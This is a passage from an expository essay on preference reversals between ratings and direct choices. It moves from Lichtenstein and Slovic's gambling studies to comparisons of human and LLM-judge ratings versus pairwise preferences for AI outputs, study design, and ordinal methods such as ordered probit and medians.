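| Experiment | Chose the safe bet: share of choices where the risky bet got the higher price | Chose the risky bet: share of choices where the safe bet got the higher price |
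|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary bets | 83% | 6% |
| Buying prices, imaginary bets | 51% | 27% |
| Selling prices, real bets | 56% | 11% |

To rule out simple unreliability, Lichtenstein and Slovic supposed that people have one true order, which they sometimes misreport. Let p be the chance that someone truly prefers the safe bet. Let a be the share of answers that favor the safe bet in both tasks, d the share that favor the risky bet in both, and b and c the shares for the two kinds of conflict. If errors in the two tasks are independent, then

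p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / [(a + d) − (b + c)]

The right-hand side is 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270 in the three experiments, but p(1 − p) can't exceed 0.25, which it reaches when p is one half. So no true order with random errors of this kind can produce these answers.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price a bet by starting with the amount they could win and lowering it to allow for the odds. They don't lower it enough, so bets with large prizes get high prices. A choice has no such starting point. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the effect again among casino patrons in Las Vegas, so it isn't limited to students playing for small stakes.

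These experiments are mostly evidence against using prices to measure preferences, though they are sometimes taken as evidence against ratings. Lichtenstein and Slovic had found earlier that ratings of a bet's attractiveness, like choices, depend mainly on the probabilities, while prices depend mainly on the payoffs.

Showing people all the options at once removes one cause of disagreement between ratings and choices, but the two can still conflict. Hsee and colleagues report a 1997 study by Nowlis and Simonson in which shoppers saw several products together. Those who chose between the products favored cheaper, lower-quality ones, such as a $139 Goldstar microwave oven. Those who rated how likely they were to buy each product favored better, more expensive ones, such as a $179 Panasonic.

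### Which answer is the true preference

To call a rating wrong, we need something to compare it with, and economists usually use choice. Bleichrodt and Pinto Prades call choice the basic primitive of economics and utility theory, and the study of cancer operations describes the standard gamble as the gold standard for individual utilities. On this view, a rating that contradicts a choice is an error, and most of the conflicts above are reversals.

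There is a good argument for this view when the rating is meant to guide the same kind of choice, because someone who consistently prices bets in one order and chooses them in another can lose money. One of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students, whose interview was published, had chosen the safe bet over the risky one three times, but had priced the risky bet at 500, 650 and 550 points and the safe one at 400 every time. Suppose the experimenter sells him the risky bet for 550 points, lets him swap it for the safe bet he prefers, and buys that back for 400. He ends up with no bet and 150 fewer points, and the experimenter can repeat the trades.

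The loop shows that the prices and choices can't both guide his trades, but not which he should change. Choice also can't be the general standard if choices disagree with each other. In the Spanish interviews, one choice task ranked a health state as better than death and another ranked the same state as worse, and Bleichrodt and Pinto Prades see no reason to prefer either task. Abellan-Perpiñan, Bleichrodt and Pinto-Prades (2009), in *The predictive validity of prospect theory versus expected utility*, go further and conclude that the standard gamble should not be used to value health, because its values did not carry over well to decisions about outcomes at different times.

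Hsee points out that people usually experience one option at a time, which is a reason to trust separate ratings instead. Someone eating a good Sunday brunch doesn't compare it with a longer buffet that also includes some mediocre dishes. Hsee also imagines a novelist who asks a critic to read two versions of a book and pick the better one. Readers will see only the published version, and they might have enjoyed the other one more. When a separate rating and a choice disagree, the rating could therefore be the better predictor of enjoyment.

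Hsee and Zhang (2004) make the same point about jobs. Side by side, a tedious job at $70,000 may look better than an interesting one at $60,000, because the difference in pay is easy to see. After a year in either job, the boredom could matter more than the extra $10,000. The evidence for this is less settled than for Hsee's other experiments. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated two of Hsee and Zhang's experiments in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, and *Distinction Bias*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, records the outcome as mixed. In one of the two experiments, people who compared scenarios overestimated how much happier they would be if they sold 160 copies of a book instead of 80.

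This argument supports ratings that people give after using an option more than ratings they give at first sight. A student who sees one dictionary in a shop can't tell whether 10,000 entries is enough, but will find out later when the words they look up are missing. Joint evaluation may therefore predict the student's later satisfaction better than separate ratings do, even though the student will own only one dictionary. Separate ratings have the advantage when people will never notice in use the difference that a comparison reveals. This is plausible for small differences in sound quality, and perhaps for small differences between two chatbot answers.

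Many psychologists go further and conclude that people often have no preference until someone asks, and then construct one from the comparisons and starting points in the question. If this is right, a rating and a choice can conflict without either being wrong, and "the ratings reversed the true preference" has no definite meaning until we say which procedure defines the true preference. To learn what people will buy, a researcher could define it by a choice between the products on the shelf. A rating after a month of use could be the standard if the aim is to learn how satisfied they will be.

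The way a question is asked doesn't determine every preference, though. No respondent in the Spanish study reversed their preference for the mildest state after a stroke, and a set of 31 good pieces is at least as useful as 24 of the same pieces, however the shop displays them. Preferences seem to depend most on the question when options are unfamiliar or close in value, or when they force a trade-off that people rarely face.

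How people react to their own contradictions might show whether they have an underlying preference. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed eleven of the students who had played for real money and told them their answers were inconsistent. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so only after seeing how the experimenter could take their points. The other two refused and insisted that both answers reflected how they felt. The students who changed may have recognized a mistake, but the interviewers pushed harder the longer a student resisted, so some may only have given in.

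## Ratings of AI outputs compared with direct preferences

AI developers ask people or LLM judges to rate outputs one at a time, and also to choose the better of two. Several studies have collected both kinds of answer for the same outputs and found that they often disagree, but many of the disagreements are not reversals. Often two outputs tie in one format but not in the other. In other cases, the raters might have contradicted themselves just as often if they had answered the same question twice.

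### The GPT-3 story test

After proving that ratings can reverse a preference, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky ran an experiment in 2022 that compared short stories from five sources: human authors and four sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. From smallest to largest, the four sizes are ada, babbage, curie and davinci.

They recruited 100 crowdworkers and kept the answers from 90. Each crowdworker read 25 stories, one by each of five writers for each of five prompts. The stories appeared side by side, with letters in place of the writers' names. The crowdworkers then judged the writers in two ways.

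The first was a method that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky call system-level probabilistic assessment. Each person states the percentage chance, from 0 to 100, that one writer is better than another, with 50 meaning they have no idea. The researchers average these answers and test whether the average differs from 50. They designed the method to let readers decide how to judge a writer from individual stories, because people may reasonably differ in how they do this. One reader may prefer the writer who wins most head-to-head comparisons, while another may look at each writer's worst story.

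The second was the usual method. Each person rated the first story by each writer from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared the means.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky expected people to prefer each GPT-3 model to the next smallest one, to prefer human authors to ada, and to be indifferent between human authors and davinci. An asterisk marks results that are significant at the 10 percent level after a correction for multiple comparisons:

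| Comparison | Expected winner | Average stated chance that the first is better | First writer's lead in mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbage and ada | Babbage | 68.8%* | +0.64* |
| Curie and babbage | Curie | 63.0%* | +0.32 |
| Davinci and curie | Davinci | 57.5%* | +0.24 |
| Human and ada | Human | 58.0%* | +0.82* |
| Human and davinci | Neither | 54.4% | −0.39* |

The stated chances match all five expectations, and the ratings match two. But the two methods point in opposite directions only for human authors and davinci, and that isn't a clear reversal because the 54.4 percent is not significantly different from 50.

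For curie and davinci, the ratings differ in the expected direction, but not significantly. The leads in the table are also additive, so we can put all five writers on one scale. If ada is at 0, babbage is at 0.64, the human authors at 0.82, curie at 0.97 and davinci at 1.21. The mean ratings therefore put the four models in the expected order.

### Doubts about the expected order

The ratings favored davinci over human authors, which Ethayarajh and Jurafsky call surprising and probably incorrect. They expected readers to be indifferent because Clark and colleagues had found in 2021 that people could not tell davinci's text from human text. But a reader can like one story better without knowing which one a person wrote. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also used a newer version of davinci than the 2021 study did, and they cut each human story to the length of the longest machine-written story for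 the same prompt, so some human stories may have lost their endings. Perhaps readers did prefer davinci, and the ratings were correct for this pair.

Counting "no significant difference" as a success also favors the less sensitive method, because a method that detects nothing will always find indifference.

The stated chances are themselves inconsistent. They favor babbage over ada, curie over babbage, davinci over curie and human authors over davinci. The gap between human authors and ada should therefore be larger than any single step, yet people gave human authors only a 58 percent chance of being better than ada, compared with 69 percent for babbage. A standard model of paired comparisons multiplies the odds along such a chain. The result is 2.21 × 1.70 × 1.35 × 1.19, or about 6 to 1, which gives human authors an 86 percent chance of being better than ada.

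The wording of the questions might explain this. For the four steps in the chain, the researchers asked for the chance that the later writer was better. For the remaining pair, they asked about ada first, and the average answer was 42 percent. If people tend to overestimate these chances, all four steps look larger than they are, and the gap between human authors and ada looks smaller.

A second experiment, with images from OpenAI's DALL-E, gives some support to this explanation. The researchers asked each question in both directions and dropped anyone whose two answers added up to more than 110 percent. After this and other exclusions, 29 of 60 people remained. In the story experiment they asked in only one direction, so they could not apply this check. If the answers there were five points too high, davinci's chance against curie would be 52.5 percent, and the human authors' chance against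 davinci 49.4 percent. The two methods would then no longer give opposite rankings for any pair.

The methods also used different amounts of evidence. Each stated chance was based on five stories by each writer, while each rating was based on one. A single story can be unusually good or bad, so we would expect the ratings to be noisier even if the five-point scale introduced no error.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky reject noise as the explanation because they calculate that every test had a power close to 1 at a significance level of 0.001. Power is the chance that a test detects a real effect of a given size, and they calculated it using the effects they had observed. If the true effect is exactly large enough to reach a significance threshold, about half of all repeated studies will miss that threshold. The ratings for curie and davinci missed even the 10 percent threshold, so with effects of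 that size, the power is below one half at 10 percent and far lower at 0.001. Near-perfect power is therefore impossible for these two comparisons, and too little data remains a good explanation.

Averaging stated chances can overrule a majority, just as averaging ratings can. If three people give X a 60 percent chance of being better than Y and a fourth gives it 0 percent, the average is 45 percent and Y wins.

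### When ratings and comparisons disagree

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), a larger study, found what looks like a much more serious problem. It collected ratings and comparisons of answers by Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen crowdworkers rated single answers from 1 to 7. Thirteen others compared two answers to the same instruction and picked the better one or called them equal. Four people judged each item, and the main analysis combined the judgements of three. GPT-3.5, then a widely used OpenAI model, did both tasks on a larger set.

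Bansal and colleagues converted each pair of ratings into a winner or a tie and checked whether it matched the comparison. It didn't in about 60 percent of cases, for people and for GPT-3.5. Their tables show what these mismatches consist of:

| Result | People, 500 pairs | GPT-3.5, 42,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Tie in both formats | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Tie in one format only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
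| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

About three quarters of the human mismatches, and an even larger share of GPT-3.5's, involve a tie in one format but not the other. GPT-3.5 had so many ties partly because Bansal and colleagues ran each comparison twice, with the answers in both orders, and recorded a tie if the choice changed.

Among pairs where ratings and direct preferences both produce a winner, the winners differ 34 percent of the time for humans and 38 percent for GPT-3.5. That is still a lot, since guessing would make them differ 50 percent of the time.

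Random error could produce figures this high. Suppose every pair has a true winner, each format identifies it with probability p, and the errors are independent. The formats then disagree on the winner with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 34 percent when p is 78 percent and 38 percent when p is 74 percent. So if each format is wrong about a quarter of the time, we would see this much disagreement even if the two formats did not favor different kinds of answers.

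The agreement between annotators suggests that people do make errors of this size. Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth person's choices with the majority choice of the other three. They gave one point for a match and half a point when only one side said "equal", and the average score was 62.7 percent. Scoring the match between ratings and comparisons in the same way gives 40.6 + 45.0/2, or 63.1 percent. So the two formats agreed about as well as people did when answering the same comparison question.

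This benchmark is slightly too lenient. Combining three people's answers removes some noise, so two combined verdicts should agree with each other more often than one person agrees with a group. A real difference between the formats may remain, but it is much smaller than the 60 percent suggests.

People's direct preferences can also change when they repeat a comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of AI responses and later compared some of the pairs again. They preferred the same response both times in 68 percent of 75 repeated comparisons. The figure was 74 percent when they had first called one response "much better" and 59 percent when they had called it "slightly better". Some of the changes may have been to "about the same", so these figures don't show how often participants reversed their preference.

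In a third format, Bansal and colleagues showed annotators two answers together and had them rate each from 1 to 7. The resulting order disagreed with the order from separate ratings in 58 percent of 500 comparisons. Both formats used the same seven categories, so the number of categories can't explain the disagreement. Either seeing the answers together changed the judgements, or the ratings were noisy. We can't tell which without repeated ratings in the same format.

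Annotators' written explanations suggest that some differences were real. In one case, annotators who compared two answers liked the dense one and found the other dull, while those who rated the answers marked the dense one down heavily for not following the instructions. But different people did the two tasks, so this may be a difference in taste.

### Which system won under each format

Both answers in each of these pairs came from Alpaca, so the table can't show whether ratings reverse the order of two systems. To test this, Bansal and colleagues trained two reward models, which predict how good an answer is, one on GPT-3.5's ratings and the other on its comparisons. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 Alpaca answers to each of 553 new instructions. People judged these picks against answers from DaVinci-003, a later OpenAI model.

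The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate:

| Answers picked by | Judged by comparisons | Judged by ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on ratings | +5.3 | +5.0 |
| Model trained on comparisons | +11.2 | +4.3 |

When a model trained on comparisons competes with one trained on ratings, the winner is the one trained on the type of feedback people use to judge the answers. Bansal and colleagues found a similar pattern with GPT-3.5 as the judge.

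However, the lead in the right-hand column is only 0.7 points. A win rate measured on 553 instructions has a standard error of about 2 points, so the ratings show a near tie. The 5.9-point lead in the other column is about two standard errors of the difference if we treat the two win rates as independent. The formats may differ in how much they favor the second system, but the evidence that they favor different systems is weak. Under both formats, both reward models improved on plain Alpaca.

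Unequal steps between rating categories can't explain the pattern. Bansal and colleagues gave the win to whichever answer had the higher rating here, rather than averaging the ratings, and changing the size of the steps doesn't change which rating is higher. Differences between raters, or between judging one answer at a time and judging two together, could still contribute to it.

### Newer evidence from experts

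Crowdworkers judging a weak model may have had few strong preferences to report. More recent studies use experts.

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practicing attorneys to evaluate legal work by Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. For each of 30 tasks, the researchers prompted the model to write versions at three levels of quality. The attorneys compared versions directly and scored them with a rubric, a list of criteria that add or subtract points.

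In the comparisons, the attorneys preferred the version meant to be better 66.9 percent of the time. The rubric scores had a corresponding win rate of 54.2 percent, barely above chance. The difference is larger when the judgements on each task are combined. The average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics.

An average correlation of 0.150 implies that the rubrics put the versions in a mostly reversed order on at least seven of the 30 tasks, unless some scores tied. With three versions and no ties, the correlation for a task can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. If it were negative on six tasks or fewer, the average would be at least 0.2.

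This is the strongest evidence here that scores can rank the worse output higher, but it isn't evidence that Likert items do so. A rubric measures whether a document contains particular things rather than how good it is overall, so a document can meet more of the criteria and still be worse. The intended ranking also comes from the prompts, so it isn't an independent measure of quality, although the attorneys' comparisons support it.

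The closest study to a controlled test of Likert ratings uses paintings instead of AI outputs. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five for each of three genres. The same experts rated the paintings from 1 to 5 and compared them in pairs, on the same five qualities, including composition and brush technique.

The experts agreed with each other more when making comparisons than when giving ratings. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement between rankings to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of genre and quality, and it remained higher when Zhao and colleagues used equal numbers of judgements.

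Some of this advantage probably comes from ties. Each genre has 50 paintings, which make 1,225 pairs, and an expert who sorts them into five categories has to leave at least 225 pairs tied. Agreement between experts also doesn't show how often an expert rates one painting higher but picks the other in a direct comparison. Zhao and colleagues could calculate this from their data, but they report only the agreement figures and similar measures of stability.

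### Ties in LLM ratings

LLM judges produce even more ties than people do. In *TrustJudge*, Wang and colleagues report that the ratings and comparisons of one judge, Llama-3.1-70B, conflicted in 23.32 percent of pairs. This figure includes pairs with opposite winners and pairs with a tie in one format and a winner in the other. Like Bansal and colleagues, they recorded a tie whenever a judge's choice changed with the order of the responses, so a judge that favors whichever response comes first has more ties and therefore more conflicts. They don't report how many conflicts involve ties, but the share of pairs with opposite winners is at most 23.32 percent and probably much lower.

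Part of the conflict comes from reducing the judge's answer to a whole number. When Wang and colleagues used unrounded mean scores instead, the conflict rate fell to 17.08 percent, though for GPT-4o it fell only from 27.95 to 25.50 percent. The highest rate they report is 58.75 percent, for a small model trained to reason at length. This is about twice the rate of an ordinary model of similar size. They suspect that training in mathematics damaged the model's ability to judge.

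Another study allows a cleaner count. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 models rate pairs of responses, one response at a time. GPT-4 had already picked the better response in each pair. They report how often the preferred response got a higher rating, and how often it got at least an equal one. The difference between these figures is the share of ties, and the remainder is the share of opposite orders:

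| Judge | Categories | Same order | Tie | Opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 70B | 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 5 | 35.7% | 51.8% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 10 | 38.9% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

With five categories, ties are far more common than opposite orders for all three judges. A finer scale limits rounding error but can't add information that the judge doesn't have. With ten categories, there are fewer ties, but the share of opposite orders rises for all 12 models. For Llama 70B, the longer scale added 11.1 points to the share of correct orders and 4.3 to the share of opposite ones. For InternLM2.5, it added 17.4 and 17.8 points, about what breaking the ties at random would produce.

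The benchmark here is GPT-4's preference, not the judge's own, so ratings that reverse it may mean only that the judge and GPT-4 disagree. The ratings were also unstable. When Girrbach and colleagues repeated each rating ten times, even the most consistent models gave their most common score only 70 to 80 percent of the time, and the least consistent gave it 40 to 50 percent.

### When the comparison is wrong

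So far, we have treated the direct comparison as the standard and asked how often ratings disagree with it. But in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found cases where LLM judges did better with ratings than with comparisons.

Researchers took pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench and recorded which answer a judge model preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions to leave the content unchanged. The judges now preferred the rewritten answer in about 35 percent of cases when they compared the two, and in about 9 percent when they rated each answer from 1 to 7. The figures were similar for all three styles and for all four judges, which came from the Llama and Qwen families.

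This doesn't prove the ratings were right, because MT-Bench answers have no objectively correct order and a rewrite could improve an answer. Judges who use only a small part of the rating scale would also produce few changes.

A second experiment answers both objections. Tripathi and colleagues wrote prompts with formatting rules that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs, and told the judges to consider only those rules. When two answers followed the rules equally well, the judges gave them identical ratings in 85 to 93 percent of cases, but declared a tie in only 2 to 7 percent of cases when comparing them directly. When one answer broke a rule, the judges usually identified the better answer with either method. But when the worse answer sounded more assertive, the accuracy of ratings hardly changed, while the accuracy of comparisons dropped sharply, especially if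 the worse answer broke only one or two of the three rules.

Seeing two answers together makes some differences easier to judge, as with Hsee's dictionaries, but it can also draw attention to differences that shouldn't count. When Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive, those models rose considerably in a ranking based on comparisons and less in one based on ratings. If an LLM judge ranks two systems one way when rating them and the opposite way when comparing them, we can't assume that the ratings are wrong.

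### Asking the same judge again

To know whether two formats really conflict, we need to know how often repeated runs of the same format disagree. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, to compare the same pair of responses 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6 percent of the verdicts differed from the task's majority verdict. If 14 percent of verdicts on a task differ from the majority, two runs will disagree about 24 percent of the time.

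Individual tasks varied widely around this average. On about half of them, the verdicts were almost always the same. On about 28 percent of tasks, more than a fifth of the verdicts differed from the majority, and for one judge on one reasoning task, 56 percent did, which is possible because ties count as a third verdict. Turning off the random sampling of words reduced the average to 2.8 percent for one judge and 7.9 percent for the other. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning changed the majority winner in 5 of 20 cases.

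Yagubyan also had the judges score each response 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. The average gap between the two responses to a task was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, yet the judges often picked a clear winner when they compared the responses directly. Yagubyan concludes that comparisons can exaggerate very small differences.

That may be true, but the evidence allows another explanation. The responses averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which left little room on the scale to show that one was better. The significance test also found no overall difference between the models' scores across the 29 tasks, but a judge could still have had a real preference on each task if those preferences favored different models on different tasks.

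Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, show why inconsistent verdicts on single pairs may have little effect on a ranking. They had six newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and nano, compare school texts and student essays that people had already rated. Each model judged every pair twice, once in each order. On the school texts, GPT-5.4 mini gave the same verdict both times for 96 percent of the pairs furthest apart in the human ratings, but only 66 percent of the closest pairs.

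A wrong verdict on a close pair barely affects the overall ranking. Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, gave consistent verdicts on only 22 percent of the school text pairs, compared with 78 percent for GPT-5.4 nano, yet their rankings correlated almost equally well with the human ranking (0.68 and 0.69). Across models and datasets, consistency on distant pairs predicted ranking quality well (a correlation of 0.90), but overall consistency did not predict it reliably.

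If ratings and comparisons disagree mostly about close pairs, and in both directions, the disagreements largely cancel when we average over many outputs. Conflicts in a few percent of pairs could matter more if they all favored the same system.

### A design that would isolate the scale

None of these experiments isolates the rating scale as the cause of a reversal. Each changes something else at the same time, such as the raters, the number of outputs they read, the question, or whether they see one output or two. A study that isolated the scale would need the following features:

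- The same people judge the same outputs in both formats, in random order and in separate sessions.
- They always see both outputs together and answer the same question about overall quality. In one session they rate each output, and in the other they choose between them.
- People can report a tie in either format, and the researcher counts ties separately from opposite winners.
- People repeat some of the judgements in each format.

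The repeats show how much disagreement to expect from noise. Suppose ratings identify the true winner with probability p and comparisons with probability q, with independent errors. Two rounds of ratings then name opposite winners with probability 2p(1 − p), and two rounds of comparisons do so with probability 2q(1 − q). A round of ratings and a round of comparisons conflict with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

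If p is 80 percent and q is 90 percent, repeated ratings conflict in 32 percent of pairs and repeated comparisons in 18 percent. Noise alone makes the two formats conflict in 26 percent of pairs, so only a conflict rate above 26 percent suggests a difference between the formats. Close pairs are noisier than distant ones, so the researcher should calculate these rates separately for close and distant pairs.

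The conflicts also have to favor one system. In Bansal and colleagues' data, "response 1" and "response 2" are arbitrary labels for two answers by the same model, so conflicts in the two directions are bound to be about equally common. With two different systems, a researcher can count how often the ratings favor Y while the comparison favors X, and how often the opposite happens. Noise alone can make these counts unequal if X usually wins, so the researcher needs the repeats here too.

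Some people may have no stable preference to reverse. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many judgements used to train AI systems are answers people make up on the spot. They recommend repeating questions and varying the wording and order to find out which answers are stable. When they removed the least consistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. A study of reversals should therefore report its results separately for people who answer consistently.

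Even a perfect set of comparisons between outputs isn't enough to determine which system people prefer. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that a system can win most comparisons and still be the worse choice if it occasionally fails catastrophically. So the study also needs people to choose between the systems directly. They could read many outputs from both, then pick the system that will handle their next real task.

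Suppose most people pick output X over output Y, but Y has the higher mean rating on a five-point scale. A researcher can look for the cause by randomly assigning people to different scales. If X has the higher mean on a scale with a hundred categories over the same range, rounding probably caused the reversal. If X has the higher mean only when the scale has more room above the usual top answer, the open top category is the more likely cause. Unequal steps between categories could still cause a reversal on both of these scales, and to detect them the researcher would have to ask people to choose between gambles on outputs of different quality.

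## Methods that prevent reversals and where each fails

Most remedies for reversals remove one or two causes and leave the rest. Some can also rank the worse option first when the mean rating would have been right, so it helps to know which cause is likely before choosing a method. For example, if one option has a larger share of ratings above every category except the highest, its mean will be higher under any numbering that keeps the categories in order. A researcher who worries only about unequal steps between categories can then keep the mean.

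### Ordered probit with separate spreads

Ordered probit estimates the cut-points instead of assuming equal steps. If each option also gets its own standard deviation, the model can correct reversals that come from unequal spread. Bürkner and Vuorre demonstrate this with a survey in which 829 Americans said whether the government should fund stem-cell research, from "definitely not fund" (1) to "definitely fund" (4). They compare people with fundamentalist, moderate and liberal religious beliefs, in four steps:

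1. Choose a reference group, here the moderates, and set its latent mean to 0 and its standard deviation to 1.
2. Give all groups the same cut-points, but let every other group have its own mean and standard deviation. The software estimates the logarithm of 1/σ, which keeps σ positive.
3. Calculate the probability of each rating from these values, and search for the values that fit the observed ratings best.
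4. Fit a second model with equal spreads, and compare how well the two models predict ratings left out of the fitting.

| Group | Mean rating | Latent mean, equal spreads | Latent mean, separate spreads | Latent standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamentalist | 2.71 | −0.24 | −0.25 | 1.09 |
| Moderate | 2.93 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Liberal | 3.16 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 1.26 |

All three methods give the same order, and the model with separate spreads predicts only slightly better. The latent curves for liberals and moderates cross at about the 6th percentile, so the liberals' lead over moderates holds unless differences among the most hostile few percent matter more than all the others.

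Standard ordered probit assumes equal spreads, so it can't correct a reversal caused by unequal spread. With two options, it ranks them as if it had cut a normal curve into slices that match how often people chose each category overall, and then recoded each category as the average of its slice. In the earlier example where B was better but its judgements varied six times as much, A dominated in the ratings, so an equal-spread probit would also put A first.

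Syiem and Velloso argue that researchers in human-computer interaction should adopt ordinal regression, which includes ordered probit. Of the 527 tests they could classify in the 94 papers they reviewed, 319 assumed equal steps between ratings, including 154 that used methods people often choose in order to avoid strong assumptions. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, for instance, subtracts each person's two ratings before ranking the differences, so recoding the ratings can change its result. Only ten analyses used the kind of ordinal regression they recommend.

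In another reanalyzed study, people learned to assemble a puzzle in virtual reality, either by doing it or by watching an avatar do it. The original analysis of variance, which compares means, found no significant differences in workload between four ways of learning. With ordered probit, people who watched their own avatar reported less physical demand (p = 0.019) and more stress (p = 0.037) than people who did the task.

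I don't find this very persuasive. The analysis of variance tested all four groups at once, while the ordered probit compared three groups with the fourth on nine questions. Of those 27 tests, one or two would have p-values below 0.05 by chance. Syiem and Velloso call the disagreement between the confidence intervals for physical demand minor. They also assume equal spreads in their examples, although they explain how to relax this assumption.

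Simulations give stronger evidence, but it concerns missed differences rather than reversals. In *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, Howcroft and Rieser (2021) fitted ordered probit models to six sets of ratings of computer-generated text, then used the results to simulate new studies. Each study compared two systems, with 50, 100 or 500 texts per system and 3 or 10 ratings per text. The true difference between the systems ranged from a quarter of the distance between neighboring cut-points to the full distance. They simulated 100 studies for each combination and analyzed each study with both an ordinal model and a model that treats ratings as plain numbers. Both models allowed for lenient raters and for texts that tend to get high ratings.

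The ordinal model detected the difference more often in every setting, and needed about 50 texts to match the numerical model with 100. Its advantage was largest for small differences and noisy ratings. Small differences matter because 9 of the 12 real differences that Howcroft and Rieser estimated were smaller than three quarters of the distance between cut-points. With 100 texts and three ratings each, only the ordinal model had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size, except when the ratings varied little.

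Howcroft and Rieser simulated their data from an ordered probit, so the ordinal model had the right structure. They also made one system's judgements a shifted copy of the other's, which rules out a systematic reversal. The simulations are a good reason to use ordinal models in small studies, but they don't show that these models correct a reversed order of two systems.

An ordered probit model that estimates a separate spread for each item can correct a reversal, as long as the underlying judgements are roughly normal. If most ratings fall in an end category, as they did for *Miss Sloane*, the estimated mean depends heavily on judgements the scale can't distinguish, and the model may reverse an order that the mean ratings had right. As Bond and Lang object, stretching the latent scale can still reorder the means. The *brms workshop* slides (2020) acknowledge that nobody knows how often ordered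 probit and the usual comparison of means differ in practice.

### Comparing medians

Medians avoid the problem of unequal steps because they depend only on order. Let m be an option's median judgement, the lowest level with at least half of the judgements at or below it. If a judgement on a cut-point counts in the lower category, then a rating is k or lower exactly when the judgement is at or below the kth cut-point, so at least half of the ratings are k or lower exactly when m is at or below that cut-point. The median rating is therefore the category that contains m.

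If X has a higher median judgement than Y and both have the same cut-points, X's median falls in the same category as Y's or a higher one, so the median ratings can tie but can't reverse. Recoding the categories changes the label on the median rating but not the category it falls in.

The proof requires the median to be a single middle value. Many people average the two middle ratings when the number of ratings is even, which makes the result depend on the numbers assigned to the categories. In the rounding example, X's texts all got a 2 and Y's were split evenly between 2 and 3. Averaging gives median ratings of 2 for X and 2.5 for Y, although the true medians, calculated the same way, are 1.9 for X and 1.7 for Y. With the definition above, both median ratings are 2.

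Medians often tie on short scales. In the stem-cell survey, all three groups have a median rating of 3, even though liberals have the largest share of ratings above every category.

Chen, Oparina and colleagues (2019) avoid these ties by comparing medians of the latent judgement, which an ordered probit with separate spreads already estimates. They report in *Have Econometric Analyses of Happiness Data Been Futile?*, an earlier version of *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes*, that the estimated medians pointed in the same direction as the original studies for all nine happiness findings that Bond and Lang challenged. The findings therefore hold for medians, provided that latent happiness has a symmetric distribution.

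Chen and colleagues relaxed that condition by developing a median regression that doesn't assume any particular shape. They applied it to American happiness surveys and found support for the Easterlin paradox, the observation that richer people are happier at any one time but people don't become happier as their country gets richer.

*The Analysis of Human Feelings* (Bloem and Oswald, 2022) proposes a simpler check for data on feelings, called the dichotomous-around-the-median test. The researcher splits the ratings at the median into high and low and repeats the analysis. Two categories have only one step between them, so recoding can't affect the result.

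Where researchers split ratings into high and low can still reverse the direction of a preference. Suppose restaurants A and B get ten ratings each. A's are all 3s, while B's are 60 percent 2s and 40 percent 5s, so the median of all twenty is 3. Counting only ratings above 3 as high favors B, 40 percent to 0, but counting 3s as high too favors A, 100 percent to 40 percent. A researcher should therefore try both splits and treat a disagreement as a sign that the result depends on the size of the steps between ratings.

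Medians also differ from expected utility because they reflect only the middle outcome. A chatbot that answers 51 percent of questions well and gives useless answers to the rest has the same median as one that answers them all well.

### Finer and continuous scales

Finer scales limit rounding error. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also recommend continuous scales because they avoid treating ordered categories as equally spaced. This reason is weaker, because raters may not treat equal distances on a line from 0 to 100 as equal differences.

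Suppose the diner marks poor meals at 25, decent ones at 50 and superb ones at 100. Restaurant A, where every meal is decent, averages 50. Restaurant B, where 60% of meals are poor and 40% are superb, averages 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 100 = 55. The diner prefers A, as before, but the finer scale still ranks B first.

Differences in severity also remain, since a strict rater can give lower marks than a lenient one on any scale. Defining the ends of the scale with shared examples of the best and worst outcomes can reduce this problem, but it doesn't determine where a decent meal belongs between them.

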